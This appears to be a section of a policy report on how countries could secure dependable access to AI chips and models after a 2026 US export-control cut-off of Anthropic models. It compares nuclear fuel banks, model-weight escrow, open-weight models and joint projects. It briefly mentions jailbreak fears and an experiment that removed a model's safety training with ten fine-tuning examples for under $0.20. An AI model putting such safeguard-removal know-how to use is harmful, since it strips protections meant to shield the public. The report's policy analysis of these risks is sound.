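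Americans also regained access first. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos to some American organisations but was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. People defending banks and power grids in allied countries had to wait at least four days longer than their American counterparts. The tool mattered to them because attackers might soon have something similar.

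The measurable damage was probably small. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and many could go back to Opus 4.8. Customers would find it much harder to cope with a longer cut-off, or one that covered every recent American model. The greater damage was to foreign customers' confidence, because they learned that the US government could remove a commercial product worldwide in an evening without giving them a reason.

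#### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department had to treat the use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had concluded in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Cloud companies had relied on these opinions for years.

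Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument in more detail. The export rules let BIS restrict the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to them. The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the same rules let companies give finished programs to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from them. If that possibility does not make sharing a program a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably should not make giving access to Fable one.

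Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, which made the case much less urgent. Members of the House of Representatives questioned the new use of export controls in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

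A court victory for the customers might not protect them for long, since Congress could pass a law giving BIS the authority it lacks. The November rule also removed the listed control on exporting the weights of the most powerful models, a control that the Diffusion Rule had introduced but that was never enforced. The department has now asserted its power most forcefully over models' answers, even though sending someone the weights transfers far more than answering a question does.

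### Access by request

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, received no such directive for its next model, GPT-5.6. It showed the model to the government before release. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

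Three weeks later CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because the June executive order on AI had set up voluntary cooperation before release, and a company that had just seen Anthropic lose its main product for 19 days would have good reason to accept a government request.

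Supply guarantees are hard to apply when a government restricts access by request. A guarantee that takes effect when a government refuses a licence would not have covered GPT-5.6, because no government had refused one. An allied customer left off the list of partners could have pointed only to a delayed product launch, and companies often delay launches.

### The American case for keeping the power

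The US government has serious reasons to want to be able to stop access quickly. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Reuters reported that the government feared misuse by Chinese, Russian or other military intelligence services. According to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), experts were particularly worried about industries such as banking that run on complicated systems, some decades old.

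An official who learns of a jailbreak cannot know at first how serious it is. If it unlocks everything the model can do, attackers could use it within hours, and cutting them off later would not undo the damage. Waiting for a full technical review would have been safer for customers in June but might be disastrous another time. When the department cleared Mythos for selected American institutions after two weeks, its spokesman stressed how quickly the department had worked. From this point of view, hosted access is safe enough to sell abroad because the buyer has only a short buffer. A government that could not switch a model off might not allow foreigners to use it at all.

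Allies can also pass access on, deliberately or not. Semafor reported American concern that Mythos had reached a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The same concern prompted the November chip rule. BIS (2026) explained that companies could get around existing restrictions by renting American chips in third countries. Distillation adds to the risk, since a customer might use a hosted model's outputs to train a competing model. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot.

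These arguments justify having an emergency power better than they justify Lutnick's use of it. If the danger was a jailbreak, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, and restricting access by nationality would not have stopped him. The legal provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet the order covered the whole world. He could have barred customers from those countries and suspended everyone else only if the jailbreak proved serious. The government might answer, correctly, that spies can easily pose as British customers, but they can pose as American ones too.

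The chip rule matches its purpose more closely. It names the customers it is meant to stop, sets a threshold and gives existing users 90 days. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar for models by publishing the technical characteristics that concern it. Developers and customers would then know in advance which models the government might restrict, and the government could still act quickly when it found a problem.

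### What Pax Silica promises

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to an alliance for AI supplies. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, and the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

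The members declare that they want to build more reliable supply chains together, depend less on any one source and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration names computing power and advanced models as areas for cooperation. Although it asks members to help protect American technology, it does not promise them any quantity of chips or access to any model, exempt them from export licences, or provide a procedure for a member that another member has cut off.

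Membership has not protected them so far. Their citizens lost Fable and Mythos in June along with everyone else. Singapore is one of the five countries that came under the new chip licensing rule in November. The same rule excludes Israeli chip designers from "authorized" status, so those without separate BIS approval face immediate disruption at the factories that make their chips. The Emirates do better because BIS normally approves their licences and some listed companies need none. This treatment depends on BIS's country lists, which BIS last changed in the Emirates' favour in July 2026 and can change again.

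## Proposed guarantees for AI compute and models

Pax Silica's members have not promised to supply each other with chips or models. Researchers and think tanks have proposed arrangements that would go further, and they made most of these proposals before the cut-off of June 2026. Hardly any would be a full supply guarantee, in which someone commits to deliver after the normal supplier has stopped. Some would let a country buy chips as long as it follows certain rules. Others would spread a country's purchases over more sellers or make it part-owner of the model it uses.

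### Chips for countries that follow the rules

Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace policy, launched in 1953, the United States offered other countries help with civil nuclear power while trying to limit the military use of nuclear technology. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar exchange for AI. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that might otherwise miss out, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The shared benefits would partly compensate members for the cost of regulation. Outsiders would risk losing access to chips, but a member whose supply was cut off by another member would have no obvious remedy.

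Belfield (2024) works out such a bargain in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check that governments enforced them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that dominate chip production (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would allow large exports of the most advanced chips only to states that met the standards. A state that failed to meet them would lose these imports until it complied.

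Belfield relies on advanced chips being hard to stockpile. A company needs each new generation to stay competitive, so a country that loses access falls behind within months or years. This makes the threat of a cutoff believable, but it also gives a compliant buyer reason to worry, because suppliers could also cut it off over an unrelated dispute. The agreement would let that buyer import chips but would not oblige anyone to sell them, and Belfield describes no reserve or back-up supplier.

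He acknowledges that some countries would resent the agreement as they resent the NPT, because it would allow some states to have a technology and deny it to others. These countries could include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips and had no effective regulation of advanced AI when he wrote. China might see the agreement as hostile, although it would offer China a way to regain access, which the export controls of the time did not.

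Belfield suggests that chips could later contain a small processor that needs regular electronic certificates from another party, without which the chip would slow down or stop. This would discourage smuggling but make buyers more vulnerable, because a chip that needed a new certificate every month would give its owner a buffer of a month instead of several years.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* outlines a body that the G7 would help to found and any country could join. The body might eventually manage access to compute, mainly to keep malicious or careless users from getting large amounts. Like Belfield's agreement, it would decide who may buy but would not guarantee supply.

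### Sharing compute, models or revenue

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that rich countries and companies could share.

The first is the means of developing AI, including compute. Governments could jointly fund a pool of computers, as European countries did for the particle accelerators at CERN, and admit users under agreed criteria. Another proposal is to create regional compute "banks" for developers who have little compute. Unlike a fuel bank, these would not be intended to replace a supply that a government has cut off. Donors could also subsidise cloud computing. Dennis and colleagues see it as an advantage that a provider can adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed, but a buyer worried about a cut-off would dislike this.

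Governments or developers could instead subsidize finished models for poorer countries or charge them lower prices. They could also share money. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any enormous future profits. Money is more flexible than compute because the recipient can spend it with any supplier. It would help a country that had lost one supplier, but not if the governments of all the leading developers had told them to refuse that country.

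None of these options gives recipients a strong remedy if a supplier breaks its promise. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical because no court can easily enforce such promises and rich countries often miss their aid targets. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries gave more than the UN target of 0.7% of national income. A supplier could also use a shared benefit to pressure the recipient. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the transfer of technology and income with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities, so recipients would again have to meet conditions.

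### Contracts, local data centres and cloud promises

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht advises "middle powers", countries with substantial economies but no developer of frontier models (the most capable models of the day). He wants their governments to negotiate framework agreements with foreign developers that would cover the government's own use and set terms for private companies. He distinguishes three risks.

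| Risk | What happens | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gouging | The supplier raises prices or provides a weaker model | Contracts and software that let the buyer switch models |
| Pinching | The supplier diverts scarce computing capacity to other uses | Providers in several countries, and some domestic capacity |
| Cut-off | The supplier stops access altogether | Secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive uses, and a less advanced allied developer to fall back on |

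Leicht admits that a buyer cannot remove the third risk entirely without ruinous expense. He considers a complete cut-off unlikely because it would destroy the exporter's credibility and its companies' business. That may be true of an order that stopped every American model for a year, but the June 2026 directive covered two models for 19 days and harmed the United States much less. Governments may find such partial cut-offs more tempting.

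A country could also offer an AI company land and electricity for a data centre in return for guaranteed access to the company's models. The company would get capacity that is hard to build quickly at home, and perhaps an ally in disputes with its own government. The host would have valuable equipment on its territory.

In a cut-off, however, the host country would have more control over the data centre than over the AI service running in it. The June directive applied to foreign users regardless of where the computers were, so French customers would have lost access to an Anthropic model even if it ran in a French data centre. The developer could also lock or delete the weights remotely. The host could seize the chips and run an open-weight model on them, but it would then have plenty of compute and only the models that anyone can download.

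Cloud companies have put some promises in writing. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court forced it to stop. Amazon announced a separate European cloud based in Germany, whose staff in the EU would have their own copy of the necessary source code.

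These commitments give customers a specific remedy, which most of the research proposals lack. But Microsoft promised only to contest an order, and it could still comply while the case was pending. A court case takes much longer than a shutdown, since Anthropic switched its models off within hours of receiving the June directive. A copy of Microsoft's code might let a partner keep email and storage running but would presumably not include the weights of other developers' models.

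### Models that buyers own together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends that middle powers develop frontier models together. Members would contribute money, compute, data or researchers, and would be guaranteed access to the results. The founders would decide how to provide that access, and could license the model to members, run it centrally or publish it.

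The guarantee would be stronger if members received the model's weights, because they could then run the model without anyone's permission. If one country hosted it for all of them, that country could cut off the others, as France could with Eurodif.

The chance of a refusal also depends on the voting rules. Abecassis and colleagues expect members with different interests to find it hard to agree to withhold a model. In the earlier example of Urenco's vetoes, three governments each had a 5% chance of objecting, so the chance of a refusal was 14%. If two of them had to agree to refuse, the chance would be less than 1%.

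The main attraction is that countries share the cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that one leading training run will cost $6.6bn in 2028, though they advise caution about the figure. Suppose a country could stay at the frontier by spending that much each year. This is probably too low, because developers also pay for experiments, staff and failed attempts. If the country expected one cut-off every twenty years, building alone would be worthwhile only if each cut-off cost it more than $132bn. If ten countries split the expense equally, that threshold would fall to about $13bn for each.

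The partnership would still need chips. The EU plans five large data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, but according to the blueprint, this assumes continued access to hardware sold mostly by American companies. A US export ban could therefore stop the partnership from training its next model. Members would not immediately lose the use of existing models, so they would be safer than customers of a hosted American service.

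Uppsala University (2026) makes a similar case and suggests that Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent, but cautions that joint ownership would not automatically make a project safer. Washington would lead Belfield's version, which would include American companies. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners' tiers affected when they received aircraft. A country that paid for a low tier might get an AI model after others had moved on to a better one.

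### How the proposals compare with the nuclear schemes

| Part of the guarantee | Nuclear fuel | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government's promise | Britain's bond and Russia's reserve include advance promises on export licences | No equivalent promise from Washington; some companies promise to challenge orders |
| Trigger | The IAEA's Director General rules on the interruption | Mostly undefined |
| Eligibility | Comprehensive safeguards and no open safeguards issue | Proposed safety standards, with no international inspectorate |
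| Reserve | About 170 tonnes of uranium in the IAEA and Russian stocks | None |
| Ownership | Urenco, Eurodif and Angarsk | Joint projects on paper |
| Outside option | Other enrichers, or the buyer's own plant | Rival developers, open-weight models, or the buyer's own model |

The lack of a government promise is the most serious gap. The United States has one precedent, its export programme for "validated end users" (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Since 2007 the programme has let approved foreign companies receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment, provided they accept monitoring and limits on use. But the government can withdraw approval, and in August 2025 it announced that it would do so for the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. An AI version of Britain's bond would have to limit the government's power to withdraw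 approval for a fixed period.

The trigger would also need more careful drafting than it does for fuel. A supplier of AI can slow a service, substitute a weaker model or release its best model only at home. Each could have a commercial explanation, so a buyer would struggle to prove a political motive. It would be easier to check whether the supplier's domestic customers had better access. For example, a guarantee could take effect once eligible foreign customers had waited a fixed number of days for a model that Americans could already use. In June 2026 this would have covered the delay of at least four days before allied organisations regained Mythos, but not the previous fortnight, when American customers had also lost it.

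Eligibility is harder to determine because nobody can measure safe AI development as precisely as inspectors can weigh uranium. Belfield wants an AI agency to start with published company policies and add inspections gradually. He notes that the IAEA took about thirteen years to reach its standard inspection agreement. Until an AI agency had authority comparable to the IAEA's, the supplier's government would probably decide who qualified, as the US government does for the American fuel reserve.

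### Fuel, chips and weights

Researchers borrow ideas from nuclear policy because sensitive nuclear work and AI training have much in common. Sastry and colleagues point out that enriching uranium and training a model both require large investments and have both peaceful and harmful uses. Governments can also measure the main inputs. Belfield adds that the AI supply chain is more concentrated, with one to three companies at many stages, whereas each controlled nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers. These similarities help suppliers control exports but are much less useful for designing a guarantee, because the goods behave differently after delivery.

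| | Reactor fuel | Chips | Hosted model | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the buyer store it? | Yes, for years | Yes, but newer chips soon outperform it | No | Yes, but newer models soon overtake it |
| Can the supplier take it back? | Not easily | Not easily, unless the chips need certificates | Yes, at once | No |
| Can the buyer copy it? | No | No | Only partly, through distillation | Yes, at almost no cost |
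| Does supplying one buyer leave less for others? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if computing capacity is short | No, but each user needs chips |
| How directly can the buyer misuse it? | After further processing | By training or running a harmful model | Directly, although the developer can monitor and block requests | Directly, and the buyer can remove safeguards |

A chip reserve would lose value much faster than a uranium reserve. Gomes cites Stanford's estimate that AI hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. If a government spent $387m on chips, the estimated cost of replacing the IAEA's uranium, the same computing power would cost about $190m after two years and $65m after five, while the uranium would still fuel the same reactor. Old chips can still do the work they did when new, such as running a hospital's software, but leaving them in a warehouse would be wasteful. A government would do better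 to use them every day and set other work aside in an emergency.

Suppliers may also need their computing capacity in a crisis. A government facing a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks would probably want to serve its own defenders first, much as India kept vaccines for its own population. Model weights, like a GPS signal, can be shared without leaving less for anyone else, but nobody can switch off a copy of the weights. The supplier therefore has to choose between promising a hosted service, which it can withdraw and may run short of, and handing over weights permanently.

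### A model in escrow

Nobody appears to have published a plan for an AI fuel bank, in which an international body would hold a model and release it to an eligible country whose supply was cut off. Software companies use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which the supplier leaves its source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier fails. An AI supplier would have to deposit the model's weights.

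The closest proposal depends on new hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would pair each AI chip with a tamper-resistant security processor that enforces agreed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that one state could irrevocably place a model on other states' devices, and that the recipients could then use it in complete privacy. Because the supplier would deliver the model before any dispute began, the buyer would not have to trust it later. Ideally, the devices would also stop recipients from copying the weights. Gomes notes, however, that existing chips could have some of these features at best, and that early versions might have to trade off security against the range of rules they could enforce.

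An ordinary escrow agent would need to protect the weights as well as the developer does. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. That level should stop organised criminals. Every extra copy adds risk. If each of ten sites had an independent 2% chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft a year would be 18%. A thief cannot easily carry away a cylinder containing two tonnes of uranium compound, but could copy weights without anyone noticing.

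#### How long the deposit stays useful

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Suppose a developer deposits a model that is the best in the world that day. Four months later, anyone can download one that is about as capable. When the buyer starts using the escrowed model, its lead over the best open one, in months of progress, is

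L − t − d

where L is the lag of open models, t is the time between the deposit and the cut-off, and d is the time needed to approve the release and install the model. If the result is negative, the open model is better.

The table assumes a four-month lag and a cut-off on a random date. It counts the lead as zero whenever the open model is better, since the buyer would then use it instead.

| The developer replaces the model every | Average lead if available at once | Average lead if release takes a month |
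|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 1.3 months | 0.8 months |
| 12 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |

With yearly deposits, the model would have a lead for only a third of the year, even if the buyer could use it immediately. The lead would also keep shrinking during the cut-off. The IAEA's uranium, by contrast, remains just as useful after a decade in storage.

Escrow would not have helped much in June 2026. Fable was so new that a quarterly deposit would probably have contained an older model, and customers could still use Opus 4.8.

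The four-month lag is an average and varies by task. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put it at three months for some capabilities but more than six months for released open models in general. A closed model may keep its lead longer in specialised work such as finding software flaws, but a government would be least willing to let a developer deposit a model with those skills.

An escrowed model could also be useful even if it were no more capable overall than the alternatives. A company that had built its software around the model would avoid the cost of switching, and the model may have better safeguards than a downloaded one. The developer could also fix faults and answer questions, unless the order that caused the cut-off forbade it.

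Finally, the lag could grow. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to release the weights of the most capable models. If the lag reached twelve months, an escrowed model replaced yearly and released within a month would lead open models by about five months on average. Escrow would then be more valuable, because it would protect against the loss of open models as well as a political cut-off.

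### Open-weight models as an outside option

A buyer that downloads an open-weight model before a dispute can keep using it without an arbiter's permission. Gomes considers such models one of the most practical routes to independent AI for countries that cannot train their own, partly because smaller versions can run on ordinary servers. He cites an estimate that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

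Open models can make a guarantee unnecessary for many buyers. If an open model prevented 70% of the loss for the hypothetical buyer from the nuclear examples, its expected loss would fall from $150m to $45m a year. Importing would then be cheaper than spending $100m a year on self-supply, even without a guarantee. An open model might well be enough for a bank's customer service department, but it might not be for a military cyber unit whose opponent has a better model.

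Open models still need computing hardware to run. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud centres with AI processors in only 30 countries, and China and the United States host nearly half of the cloud regions that offer them. Some licences restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military applications. Developers can also stop releasing better models, and Leicht thinks Chinese developers may not keep publishing their best ones once other countries depend on them.

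A buyer also has to prepare by testing the open model with its own software and having enough chips ready, just as Ukraine had to prepare for Westinghouse fuel. Governments could support an alternative by agreeing to buy from one another's companies, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends. Leicht suggests European allies could treat the French developer Mistral as a shared fallback. Their purchases would help keep it in business, but he warns governments not to force companies to use an inferior model just to support a national champion.

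### The case against guarantees

A guarantee could spread dangerous capabilities, and a promise to keep serving foreign customers would make it harder for officials to stop a serious jailbreak quickly. Safeguards can also be fragile. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack worked on both an open model and a closed one that customers could fine-tune.

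A guarantee of hosted access can allow for emergencies. The supplier could keep the right to suspend a model for two weeks if it applied the same restrictions to domestic customers, or it could guarantee only an older model whose risks it understood. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing defensive tools can protect the supplier, because cyberattacks spread across borders, and note that the United States shares data with China to prevent satellite collisions. But these arguments do not justify handing over the weights of the most dangerous models, because the supplier could not correct a mistake.

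Gomes argues that refusing access is also risky, since people may turn to smuggled chips or models that nobody monitors. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160m worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that demand continues despite export controls, but a guarantee would not have removed that demand if the buyers were ineligible.

Guarantees may also encourage dependence. CNAS (2025) advises the American government to support access to AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute. As with nuclear fuel, a buyer that accepted such an offer and neglected its own industry would give the supplier less reason to keep its word. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that if frontier AI is essential and the United States is too volatile to rely on, a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier.

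Few countries can do that, as Leicht stresses in *Import Imperatives*. He fears that a government will spend years funding a national developer that never catches up, and discover too late that it has neither a frontier model nor a good import contract. A guarantee, like the IAEA's fuel bank, could leave buyers free to develop their own capacity, so they would not have to choose between building and importing.

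A harder objection to answer is that no contract can bind the American or Chinese government. An American developer has to obey a lawful order whatever it has promised its customers, and a later Congress can change the law. China's government could tell its developers to stop publishing weights. A promise can still make a cut-off more damaging to the supplier, especially if the buyer controls something the supplier needs. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. They could tie these exports to continued access to American models, although both would hesitate to threaten a country they rely on for defence.

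*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more drastic arrangement, in which each group of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding an operating licence. This would give the United States a strong reason to keep its promises. But it would have to install a way to shut down its own data centres, and a mistake or a hacked licence system could stop services in countries not involved in a dispute. Countries with no essential technology to withhold would have little bargaining power outside such a group. For them, a tested open-weight model on chips they already own is probably more dependable than a promise from the United States or China.
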